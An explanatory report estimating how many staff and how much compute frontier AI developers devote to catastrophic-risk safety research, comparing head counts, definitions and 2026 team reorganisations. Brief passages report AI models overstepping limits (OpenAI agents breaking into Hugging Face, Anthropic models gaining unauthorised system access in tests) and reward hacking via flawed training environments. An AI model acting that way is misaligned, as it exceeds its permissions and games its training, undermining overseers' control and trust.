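# How much frontier AI companies spend on catastrophic-risk safety research: the estimates and what they show

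## What counts as safety spending, and what it is compared with

Catastrophic-risk safety research is meant to prevent mass harm from artificial intelligence (AI), such as people losing control of an AI system or an AI system helping someone make a mass-casualty weapon. Much of it takes place inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. No frontier developer appears to publish an audited figure for its spending on this research, so outsiders estimate the amount from staff lists, leaks, company statements about computing power, publication counts and financial accounts. Their estimates depend a good deal on what they count as safety and which total they divide it by.

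### The companies and what they disclose

A figure for "the frontier companies" means little unless it names them, because sources include different companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, covers the five largest frontier developers in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, because it counts every company that has published a policy for handling severe risks from its models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

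OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies that rent nearly all their computing power from cloud providers. The other three are part of larger businesses, which allocate chips to them and whose accounts also cover many other activities. Even for computing power, the best-studied quantity, Epoch AI could not determine how much of Google DeepMind's work supports Google's core business and how much is frontier AI. It reports the same problem for Meta.

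Anthropic disclosed its finances on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the company's three main costs as serving paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, with safety not among them. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. OpenAI has filed only confidentially, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it will not list in 2026.

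In the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies gave the White House starting in 2023, they "commit generally to advancing AI safety research" but specify no amount of money. The scoring scheme in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) therefore credits a company for producing safety research or tools, regardless of how much it spent on them.

### People, computing power and money

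Estimators count one of three things. People are the easiest to count from outside, and the usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work for a year or the same amount of part-time work, such as two people who each spend half their time on safety. An FTE count can be less exact than it looks, because someone has to supply the fractions. Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), put non-technical AI safety work across the whole field at about 500 FTEs. When a reader questioned the count, McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on AI safety, and that he may have guessed too high in places.

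Computing power, or compute, matters because safety researchers run experiments on AI models, and large models are expensive to run. Estimators separate research compute, used for experiments and training, from inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests. Epoch AI measures both in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could in principle do the same number of operations.

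Money covers both salaries and compute, so it is the most complete of the three measures, but it is also the hardest to get. Converting one measure into another can be badly misleading. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent. Yet OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of that year, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's own. Anthropic's compute therefore looks much smaller relative to OpenAI's when estimated from spending than from power capacity. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons for the gap: Anthropic may have added capacity late in the year, paid less for its chips, used less power-efficient ones or kept its accounts differently. The capacity estimate may also be skewed, because OpenAI was describing a rival to investors.

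### Eight kinds of work called safety

Companies use the word "safety" both for work that customers would demand anyway and for work that no customer has asked for. The first kind is commercially rewarded safety work, which customers, insurers or regulators reward a company for doing. The clearest example is reliability, which means making a model's answers correct and its behaviour predictable, because customers benefit from it and pay for it. Delaney and colleagues expect robustness, the ability to keep performing on unusual inputs, to be key to selling AI more widely, since it lets companies offer their systems for higher-stakes uses.

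Content moderation keeps a model from producing hate speech, sexual abuse or encouragement to self-harm. It benefits users, and business customers will pay for it because they do not want their brands next to such output. This incentive has limits, though, because someone whose face ends up in a fake intimate image is often not a customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites such cases as an example of a harm that the price of the product does not reflect. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies do too little research on harms from systems already in use. Its evidence includes lawsuits, some against the chatbot company Character.ai over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Lawsuits are weak evidence about research budgets, but they are a reason not to assume that companies fund all the safety work related to their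 products.

Misuse safeguards block dangerous requests, such as those for help making a biological weapon. They protect potential victims, while ordinary customers get no direct benefit and sometimes have harmless requests refused. The company still has its own reason to build safeguards, since a disaster traced to its model would ruin its reputation.

Monitoring means having people or other models watch AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and intervene when an agent goes wrong. The extra computing power this takes is called monitoring overhead. When an agent works for a customer, the customer benefits from the monitoring and may pay for it. But many agents work inside the developer, which then pays for the monitoring itself, while the benefit extends to any outsider a runaway agent might harm.

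Weight security protects a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. A company would protect its weights even if it didn't care about catastrophic risk, because they are its most valuable product, so the prices customers pay cover much of this work. The public has an interest in stronger protection, enough to stop a foreign intelligence service as well as a competitor.

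Evaluations for dangerous capabilities test whether a model could, for example, help design biological or cyber weapons or copy its own weights to another server. The demand for these tests comes from regulators and the companies' own policies, not from customers. METR found that every policy in its original study of August 2024 used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that a company commits to watch for. A company needs tests to tell whether its model has crossed a threshold. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company that writes its own tests has a reason to make them easy to pass.

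Interpretability researchers try to translate a model's inner workings into concepts that people can understand, partly in the hope of catching models that deceive their users. Most customers never notice this research, but Delaney and colleagues think it still benefits the company. It impresses the technical people the company wants to hire, and it may lead to better models and help the company comply with rules that require explainable decisions.

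Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Some of this work, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions, makes products easier to sell. Other alignment work prepares for systems whose output people can no longer judge for themselves. One such method is debate, in which two copies of an AI argue against each other and a human picks the winner. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour techniques with quick returns over speculative ones like debate. Work against power-seeking, an AI system's tendency to gather resources or influence as a means to its other goals, might even reduce sales, because the persistence and planning that make an agent useful are close to the traits researchers want to restrain. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that rivals can also use much of what exploratory safety research finds without paying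 for it.

A method can also start as safety research and become core product technology. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Delaney and colleagues conclude that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research, which aims to make models able to do more.

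### The narrow, middle and wide definitions

The narrow definition covers only catastrophic-risk safety research, meaning research intended to prevent mass harm. The middle definition adds operational work with the same purpose, such as testing each new model before release or running the filters that block weapons requests. The wide definition covers everything a company calls safety, including work that pays for itself.

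| Kind of work | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Research on keeping advanced systems under control | Also applying that research to released models | All |
| Interpretability | Research on detecting deception and dangerous goals | Also using it to check models before release | All |
| Evaluations for dangerous capabilities | Designing new tests | Also routine testing | All |
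| Security of model weights | None | All | All |
| Monitoring of agents | Research on methods | Also running the monitors | All |
| Misuse safeguards | Research on blocking mass-casualty misuse | Also running those safeguards | All |
| Content moderation | None | None | All |
| Reliability | None | None | All |

Whether to count weight security is a judgement call. Some of it is research aimed at catastrophic risk, but companies would do most of it for commercial reasons anyway, so it counts under the middle definition but not the narrow one. Delaney and colleagues also exclude measures against model theft from their category of "safe AI development", which they define as developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks. Their category is close to the narrow definition but somewhat broader, because it includes improvements to human feedback that companies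 have strong commercial reasons to fund.

Many public statements about safety spending fit more than one definition. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, writes that investment in "safety-oriented roles" looks like a rounding error compared with the money going into more powerful systems. Those roles could include both content moderators and interpretability researchers, but only the researchers would count under the narrow definition.

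### Research roles, implementation roles and embedded work

Job titles also make it hard to decide what counts as safety spending. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which trains people for AI safety work, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described two separate tracks at frontier developers. People in research roles explore and test new approaches to safety problems. People in implementation roles build those approaches into products, where a change that reduces harmful outputs must not make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Companies fill implementation roles largely from existing engineers, who already know the systems. MATS Research presents this as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, so it is good evidence that the two tracks exist but no evidence of their size.

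An engineer who moves into an implementation role in this way may never have "safety" in their job title. Safety work done by people whose team or job title does not mention safety is called embedded safety work, and it is hard to count from public records, as the data company Glass.ai tried to do. The AI company itself may not have a figure either. Suppose an engineer on a training team spends four months making a model harder to trick into giving dangerous advice, and the same change makes the model more reliable for paying customers. That work could count as a third of an FTE for the year, a sixth or none, depending on how safety work is defined and how the time is divided between the two purposes.

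Leaving out embedded work makes a count too low, especially under the middle and wide definitions, which include implementation as well as research. It is just as easy to overcount. Someone on a "safety" team may spend most of the year on content moderation, which the narrow definition excludes, but a count by team name includes that person in full. Without internal time records, an outsider cannot tell which error is larger.

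### What to divide by

A safety share is safety's part of a stated total, and the choice of total can matter more than the count. Take an invented company with 10,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are research staff, and suppose that 100 of those researchers work on safety. Safety is 1% of the company by employees and 10% by research staff. Estimates of real companies use six totals:

- **All employees** include sales, legal and support staff, so the share falls when the company hires salespeople, even if the safety teams stay as they are.
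- **Research staff** are the natural comparison for research under the narrow definition. The estimator still has to decide whether engineers who train and maintain models are researchers.
- **Research compute** covers experiments and training, for safety and capabilities alike. It shows most directly how a developer divides its scientific effort.
- **All compute** adds inference for customers. The model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) has this three-way split: a developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and can enlarge safety's part at the expense of either of the others. The total is itself uncertain. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, and the treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic models that cloud partners run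 for their own customers can move such estimates by 10 to 25%.
- **Operating expenses** are the running costs of a year, including pay, rented computing power and marketing. Accountants often list the cost of serving customers separately, and an estimator has to say whether it is in the total. At Anthropic the research and development line also includes the company's own use of its Claude models.
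- **Capital spending** goes on long-lived assets, chiefly data centres and chips. It is the least suitable total for a stand-alone developer, because cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. At Google it pays for much that has nothing to do with Google DeepMind, including capacity that Google rents to Anthropic.

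## Head counts built from public records

The easiest way to estimate a company's safety staff from outside is to look people up in public records. Stephen McAleese has done this twice for the whole field of AI safety, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, used software to do the same for four frontier developers at the request of Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who reported the result in March 2026.

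McAleese's later table has 85 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI (now SpaceXAI). The two counts are only about six months apart, and most of the difference comes from what McAleese and Glass.ai each counted as safety work.

### McAleese's list of organisations

For his 2022 head count, McAleese defined AI safety as work that reduces existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. This excludes self-driving cars and most work on bias, so his count roughly follows the narrow definition. He counted engineers and analysts as researchers, and part-timers in proportion to their hours. He also separated technical work, such as machine-learning experiments, from non-technical work on governance and policy.

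Next he listed the organisations he knew of and guessed a number of FTEs for each. He most trusted web pages that named all of an organisation's researchers, followed by answers from people who worked there, author lists on its publications, and LinkedIn's staff estimates. For DeepMind he counted the distinct authors on publications with a safety tag. For OpenAI he first had to pick out the safety publications by hand. Authorship is an awkward measure of staff time because it misses engineers who never appear on a paper and counts a co-author who spent three weeks on one the same as someone who works on safety full-time.

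He estimated that there were 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers and rounded these to 300 and 100, so his headline total of 400 is about 10% above the unrounded sum of 363. He also gave each row a 95% confidence interval. He added up the lower bounds and the upper bounds to get a range of 99 to 558 for the technical total, but the true number would be at either end only if every guess were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the true range would be narrower. But one person made all the guesses using the same rules, so the errors probably aren't independent, and the wide range may be about right.

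By September 2025 the list had grown to 70 technical organisations with 629 FTEs. Three of them had closed the year before, which left 604 active FTEs. McAleese added about 500 people in non-technical work and put the whole field at 1,100. This time he gave no ranges. He told a reader that he had based the numbers on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and that the final figure for each organisation was "an intuitive guess". The 2025 list also covers several AI security firms and a good deal of work on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Some of that may fall outside the narrow definition.

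### The rows for frontier developers

Both tables have separate rows for the companies that matter here.

| Company | Technical FTEs, 2022 | 95% range, 2022 | Technical FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | 15 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | 40 |
| Meta | no row | – | 5 |
| xAI | no row | – | no row |
| Sum | 55 | – | 90 |

Frontier developers account for about a fifth of the technical total in 2022 and about 15% of the active total in 2025. In the 2025 table, McAleese puts 50 FTEs at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, more than at any developer.

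The combined estimate for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic rises 55%, from 55 people in 2022 to 85 in 2025. This may be noise, because each company's 2025 figure lies within its 2022 range, though Anthropic's is at the very top. OpenAI's figure fell.

The non-technical estimates are even less certain. McAleese gives OpenAI and DeepMind ten people each in both years, and has no non-technical row for Anthropic. In 2022 he first estimated five for OpenAI, then doubled it after a reader commented that there were more. He rated his confidence in the OpenAI figure as low and gave it a range of 1 to 20.

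Several readers of the 2025 post thought the company figures were too low. One wrote that Google DeepMind's safety team had 40 or more people, against McAleese's 30. Another was surprised by the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind and asked what the criteria were. McAleese replied that he had based his estimates partly on the companies' research agendas and output, and had included teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He said he might be underestimating, because both companies had grown quickly. He added that many other employees might work on safety some of the time, which together could add a lot of FTEs.

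One objection was that the table listed Apart Research, a safety organisation outside the companies, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese removed the duplicate and now lists it once, with 30. (The total at the foot of the table is still 645, although the rows add up to 629.) The mistake barely affects the field total and doesn't affect the developers' figures, but the drop from 50 FTEs to 30 after someone questioned the entry suggests that the other rows are rough too.

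### The growth curve

McAleese then used the list to reconstruct the field's history. He plotted the number of FTEs for every year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted a curve to the points. An exponential curve fitted technical work best, with FTEs growing 21% a year and organisations 24% a year. A straight line fitted non-technical work well, and he described its growth as roughly 30% a year. That figure can only be some kind of average, because linear growth has no constant percentage rate.

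McAleese's figures for earlier years are the weak point. He had no head counts for years such as 2015, so he assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it is now. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers every year since its founding in 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were working on existential risk from AI then, against about 50 on McAleese's curve. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. He suggested that it might be more realistic to start each organisation at one FTE and let it grow steadily, though this would be inaccurate for organisations that grow fast and then level off. His 2022 model was similar, with each organisation growing linearly from zero, and it gave 28% growth a year. It also predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he then found with a longer list of organisations.

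The assumption that organisations stay the same size matters most for the frontier developers. It means that the curve rises only when somebody founds a new organisation. Anthropic, for example, is counted as 40 people from 2021 onward, regardless of any hiring since then. The 21% figure therefore measures how fast new safety organisations appear, weighted by their present size, and doesn't show whether the safety teams inside OpenAI or Anthropic are growing.

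Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years kept going up. His 2022 model gave fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, and his 2025 model gave more than 100. The reader reasoned that each new count must be finding people who had been in the field for years, so the current one must be missing some too. From the size of past revisions, the reader inferred that McAleese was undercounting by 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and had also changed the model.

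McAleese's tables suggest that his figure for 2016 more than doubled almost entirely because he stopped assuming that the groups had started small. Ten rows in the 2025 table date from 2016 or earlier, and they hold 108 FTEs. Eight of those rows, with 104 of the FTEs, were already on the 2022 list, so little of the increase came from finding researchers he had missed. He may well be undercounting, but the evidence for that has to come from other sources.

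The rise from 300 technical researchers in 2022 to 600 in 2025 is partly growth and partly wider counting. Of the 604 active FTEs in 2025, 243 belong to organisations founded after 2022, so they are new. The other 361 belong to organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese counted only 277 people in all. Some of that gap comes from hiring and some from groups he had left out. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, for example, dates from 2018 and has 20 FTEs in the later table but had no row in the earlier one. The tables do not show how much of the gap each explains.

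### Other counts of the field

The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours published *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), which estimated the number at about 400 FTEs, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. Hilton judged that three quarters of them did technical research.

Hilton's method is more informative than his total because he estimated the number of researchers in three ways. For technical safety research, he estimated 196 FTEs from AI Watch, a database of people in the field, and 267 from his adjusted version of McAleese's 2022 table. A third method, adapted from an estimate by Gavin Leech, also included a proportion of academic computer science and gave 580. His geometric mean was a little over 300 technical researchers and just over 100 in strategy and governance. The technical estimates differed by about a factor of three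 depending on the source, although he used one definition and did all the work in the same two days.

He left out people who were still training for the field, and engineers whose AI systems safety researchers might use but who had not built them mainly for that purpose. The database might have lacked some organisations and still listed people who had moved on, so his count could be too low or too high. His estimate had risen from 300 to 400, but he warned that this came from a better estimate and did not mean that the field had grown. He had spent three or four hours on the earlier figure.

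In the January 2026 version of *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, 80,000 Hours accepts that the field has grown a lot and thinks that even 1,100 might be too low, because McAleese included only organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major risks from AI, though not all of them on AI systems that seek power. It doesn't break down the estimate, so we can't tell how many of these people work at frontier developers. Its reason for thinking the count is too low also doesn't apply well to the developers, since McAleese's list includes OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which aren't safety organisations. If his counts for them are too low, it is more likely because he missed employees who work on safety outside the teams he could identify.

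### The Glass.ai count

Olson asked the companies for numbers, but they declined to give any. According to her column, Glass.ai instead used software to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people who do safety-related work. It found 373 who appeared to work full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai estimated that the four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so the 373 made up at most 3.4% of the workforce.

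Of the 373, Glass.ai placed 119 at Anthropic. Olson does not say how the remaining 254 are split among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and no reliable breakdown appears to have come out since. Those three companies average about 85 people each, but one could have 150 and another almost none.

Glass.ai used something close to the wide definition of safety work, counting people who align models with human values, keep the systems secure or try to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. Olson writes that the firm also counted broadly on purpose, to give the companies the benefit of the doubt. It included people with generic job titles such as "member of technical staff", from which an outsider can't tell what they work on, as well as safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws in a company's systems.

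Including bug hunters is odd because they are usually outsiders. Counting them adds to the safety staff but not to the 11,000 employees, and few of them can be working full-time on safety for the company that pays the bounty. Olson does not report how many of the 373 are bug hunters. If 50 were, removing them would lower the share to about 2.9%.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson the figures were too low but again declined to supply better ones. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety. A Google DeepMind spokeswoman said an extensive team contributed to safety across the company. xAI did not reply.

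Anthropic gave the most specific answer. It said that safety ran through all its key teams and was "not siloed into one function", and that the count of 119 "materially understates" the number of employees "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". That group is narrower than the one Glass.ai was looking for, since it probably excludes many of the people who work on users' mental health. If Anthropic is right, well over 119 of its staff fit even the narrower description, and McAleese's figure of 40 is too low by a factor of three or more. The number depends heavily on what counts as a day job, which Anthropic did not explain.

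All three companies would look better with a higher number, and each could have settled the matter by publishing its own count. A company's complaint that an outside count is too low deserves little weight when it has the payroll data and doesn't share it. Their silence doesn't prove that the true figure is small, though, because a company may not want people to check its number again the next year, perhaps after a reorganisation has moved half the team elsewhere.

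An undercount would have to be large to change the general picture. If Glass.ai had found only half of the safety staff, they would make up about 6.8% of the workforce. For that share to reach a tenth, 1,100 people would have to work on safety, almost three times as many as Glass.ai found.

Olson also mentions DeepMind's work on protein folding, for which its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, won a Nobel Prize. A core team of about a dozen people, in a company of about 4,000, did most of the work. She uses the case to argue that companies get a lot of credit for small efforts. The case is also a reason not to read too much into any head count, because a dozen people with enough computing power evidently achieved a great deal.

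### Which way the errors push

McAleese and Glass.ai used many of the same public records, and their counts share some errors. Other errors affect only one count or affect the two differently.

| Source of error | McAleese, 2025 | Glass.ai, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work outside named safety teams | Too low | Too low, but less so because of the search through generic titles |
| Staff with no publications or public profile | Too low | Too low |
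| Recent hires | Too low | Too low |
| People who have left but are still on old pages | Too high | Too high |
| Fellows and bug-bounty participants | Little effect | Too high |
| Security and everyday product harms | Mostly left out | Too high for the narrow definition |

McAleese's counts for the companies seem more likely to be too low than too high. He counted only the teams he could see, and every reader who commented on his Google DeepMind and Anthropic figures thought they were too low. Those comments are weak evidence, because people who know of missing colleagues are more likely to write in than people who think the count is too high. Still, 85 seems a reasonable minimum for the number of technical safety researchers at the three companies.

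Glass.ai's count of 373 could be too high or too low under the narrow definition, because it includes people who don't belong but probably also leaves out researchers whose profiles are vague or missing. Under the wide definition, it is more likely to be too low, since ordinary product engineers often work on content moderation and reliability.

Errors in a count do not always change the share. If a fifth of all employees, and a fifth of safety staff, have no LinkedIn profile, both the 373 and the 11,000 fall by a fifth and the share stays at 3.4%. Vague job titles distort the share more, because a safety researcher who lists herself as a member of technical staff will be included in the total but may be missing from the safety count.

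Dividing McAleese's count of 85 by the same 11,000 employees gives under 0.8%, less than a quarter of Glass.ai's share. The comparison is rough, because the 11,000 include xAI, where McAleese counted nobody, and the figures are from different dates. But it shows how much the result depends on how safety staff are defined.

### Capabilities staff

A total of 11,000 employees is a poor measure of how many people work on making models more capable. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that openings in sales and other go-to-market roles were growing fast at the leading companies. Filling these roles lowers the share of employees who work on safety, even if nothing changes in research.

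There are few direct estimates of the number of capabilities researchers, and they differ widely. In 2022 McAleese cited Benjamin Todd's estimate that more than 100,000 people worldwide worked on AI capabilities. McAleese wrote that his own estimate was far lower because he would count only people who push the state of the art forward. He gave no number, saying only that safety researchers were almost certainly fewer. His count of 300 technical safety researchers is about one for every 330 people in Todd's estimate. Counting only the people who build frontier models would give a much less extreme ratio, but nobody appears to have done this as carefully as McAleese counted safety researchers.

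Better raw data is available from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which has a database of staff, revenue and compute at AI companies and a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings. Someone could use the archive to track the share of new openings that are for safety work. That would show how the companies plan to grow, but not how many people they already have, and generic job titles would cause the same problem as before.

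One reader of McAleese's 2025 post estimated that the number of people working on capabilities was growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with his 21% for technical safety. The reader cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, a more than threefold rise in staff at Anthropic and DeepMind, and the number of machine-learning papers, which roughly doubles every two years. If both rates were right, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher would be shrinking by about 7 to 14% a year, but neither rate is reliable enough to establish this. The reader's evidence includes salespeople and university authors who don't work on frontier models, and McAleese's 21% leaves out all hiring by the developers after the start year he assigns them.

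## Staff numbers reported by insiders and by the companies

Current and former employees of frontier developers often know what colleagues with vague job titles work on, while outsiders counting staff have to guess. Few insiders have given numbers, and the best-known ones date from 2024. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about changes: teams that closed, researchers who left, and staff whom a company moved to security or safety work.

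### Team sizes stated in 2024

Google DeepMind has a team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the work people do. In August 2024 the team's leaders wrote that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, or about 90% in under two years. The nearest available starting figure is McAleese's guess of 20 technical safety researchers at DeepMind in 2022. That would put the team at about 38 people in August 2024, more than the 30 he gave for 2025 and close to the 40 or more that one of his readers reported. This is weak support for the reader's figure, because McAleese's range for 2022 was 5 to 60, which would put the 2024 team anywhere from about 10 to 114. The leaders also had a reason to stress growth, since it helps them recruit. No newer figure seems to be public, and the company gave Olson none when she asked in 2026.

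Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, told Fortune that about 30 people at the company had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, August 2024). The article uses "AGI safety" to mean techniques for keeping a future AGI from causing a catastrophe, so his count is close to the narrow definition. It excludes people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models.

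Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI who had called the race to build AGI reckless, and a falling number supported his criticism. He had also left four months earlier, so he must have learned of the later departures from others. Still, his number is fairly well supported. Goldman names ten people who had left, including co-founder John Schulman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. If all ten were among the original 30, they account for most of the 14 departures that his figures imply. OpenAI's spokesperson responded by praising the company's safety record and, as far as Goldman reports, didn't dispute the count.

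McAleese's later estimate for OpenAI, 15 people in 2025, is almost the same as Kokotajlo's 16. The two estimates may not be independent, because McAleese could easily have seen the Fortune article before choosing his figure. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. If he was right, any estimate that counts people by their published papers will miss more people at OpenAI than at a company that publishes freely.

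### What closing a team does to a count

In a hypothetical case, a company closes a safety team of 20. Eight members leave the company, seven continue the same work on other teams, and five move to product work. A count by team name falls by 20, but the number of people doing safety work falls by 13. A journalist who lists the departures finds only eight.

OpenAI's Superalignment team, to which the company had promised a fifth of its computing power, shows the difference. The team was meant to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than all of humanity combined. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after both its heads, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Counted by team name, the number of people working on this problem fell to zero, but Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams, where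 they could work on similar projects. His account is more believable than the same claim from the company would be, because it weakens his own complaint.

A team's name can also suggest more safety research than the team does. OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and moved its handful of members to other jobs. The team's task was largely to explain the company's mission to staff and the public, so closing it would hardly change a count under the narrow definition.

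Five months later OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), citing a report in Wired, says that the chief research officer, Mark Chen, announced the change in a memo to staff. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. It was the second such merger in less than two years. The memo, as Stan describes it, does not change the number of safety staff, but the merger makes them harder to tell apart from other researchers. Anyone estimating safety staff as a share of research staff now has to check whether OpenAI's figure for research staff includes them.

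The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had, at the end of July, disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this, saying it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The dispute is largely about what counts as closing a team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The number of people working on these risks might therefore be unchanged, even though a count of the Preparedness team's members could fall to zero.

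Such reorganisations may still do harm. Constantin points out that no single team now sees all the risks together. Staff who move from a dedicated safety team to a larger one may also be pulled into other work over the following months, and no public record would show it. The reports don't give the size of the Preparedness team or its members' present duties, so they don't show how much work was lost.

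### Departures in 2026

Widely covered resignations are weak evidence of staff numbers. In February 2026 Scripps News reported two resignations in the same week, both by researchers it said had built "safety guardrails". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was exploring advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would push the company to make users more dependent on the product. Under the definitions used here, that is a concern about everyday product harm. The departure of Mrinank Sharma, who led Safeguards Research at Anthropic, is a clearer loss to work on catastrophic risk. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. His team did not close when he left, however, and Anthropic could replace him.

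In October 2026 OpenAI fired three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI doesn't publish how many people now do safety work, so the share it lost is unknown. Three people would be nearly a fifth of a group of 16, the size Kokotajlo gave two years earlier, but 3% of a group of 100.

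The firings probably matter more for their effect on the evidence, since a researcher at OpenAI who knows the size of its safety teams is now less likely to state it publicly. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni's claim that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI denied punishing anyone for speaking up about safety and said the three fired employees had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Either way, the remaining staff have a new reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders, and the three warned that their former colleagues were already feeling a chilling effect.

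### Staff whom the companies moved in 2026

The most specific figures for 2026 are for staff reassignments. According to Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) or reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

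The post followed several incidents in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The effort involving the 150 does not appear to have been a response to them, since it began in early April, before the company had reported any of them. It was also temporary, and each team could return to its earlier work once it met set criteria. Most had done so by early summer, so many of the 150 had presumably gone back to building products by the time the public learned of them.

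This is a large number compared with the 119 people Glass.ai found at Anthropic in March. If Glass.ai had repeated its search in May, it would have missed nearly all the reassigned engineers, since few people update their LinkedIn profiles for a posting of two or three months. If it had counted them all, its total could have more than doubled, but most of the increase would have disappeared by August.

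The same post describes safety work that would not show up in a head count. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for reinforcement learning, the simulated tasks in which its models practise, for about a month. Some of the tasks had flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating, and Anthropic had come to see such flaws as a major cause of misbehaviour. While specialists rebuilt the system, the engineers who owned the environments tested and fixed them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Those engineers did embedded safety work for part of a month, though the fixes also improved training.

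Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a second wave of staff moves on 30 November, in an essay that also said the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were following. It is unclear whether the dozens include the researchers who moved in the spring, or how long the new postings will last.

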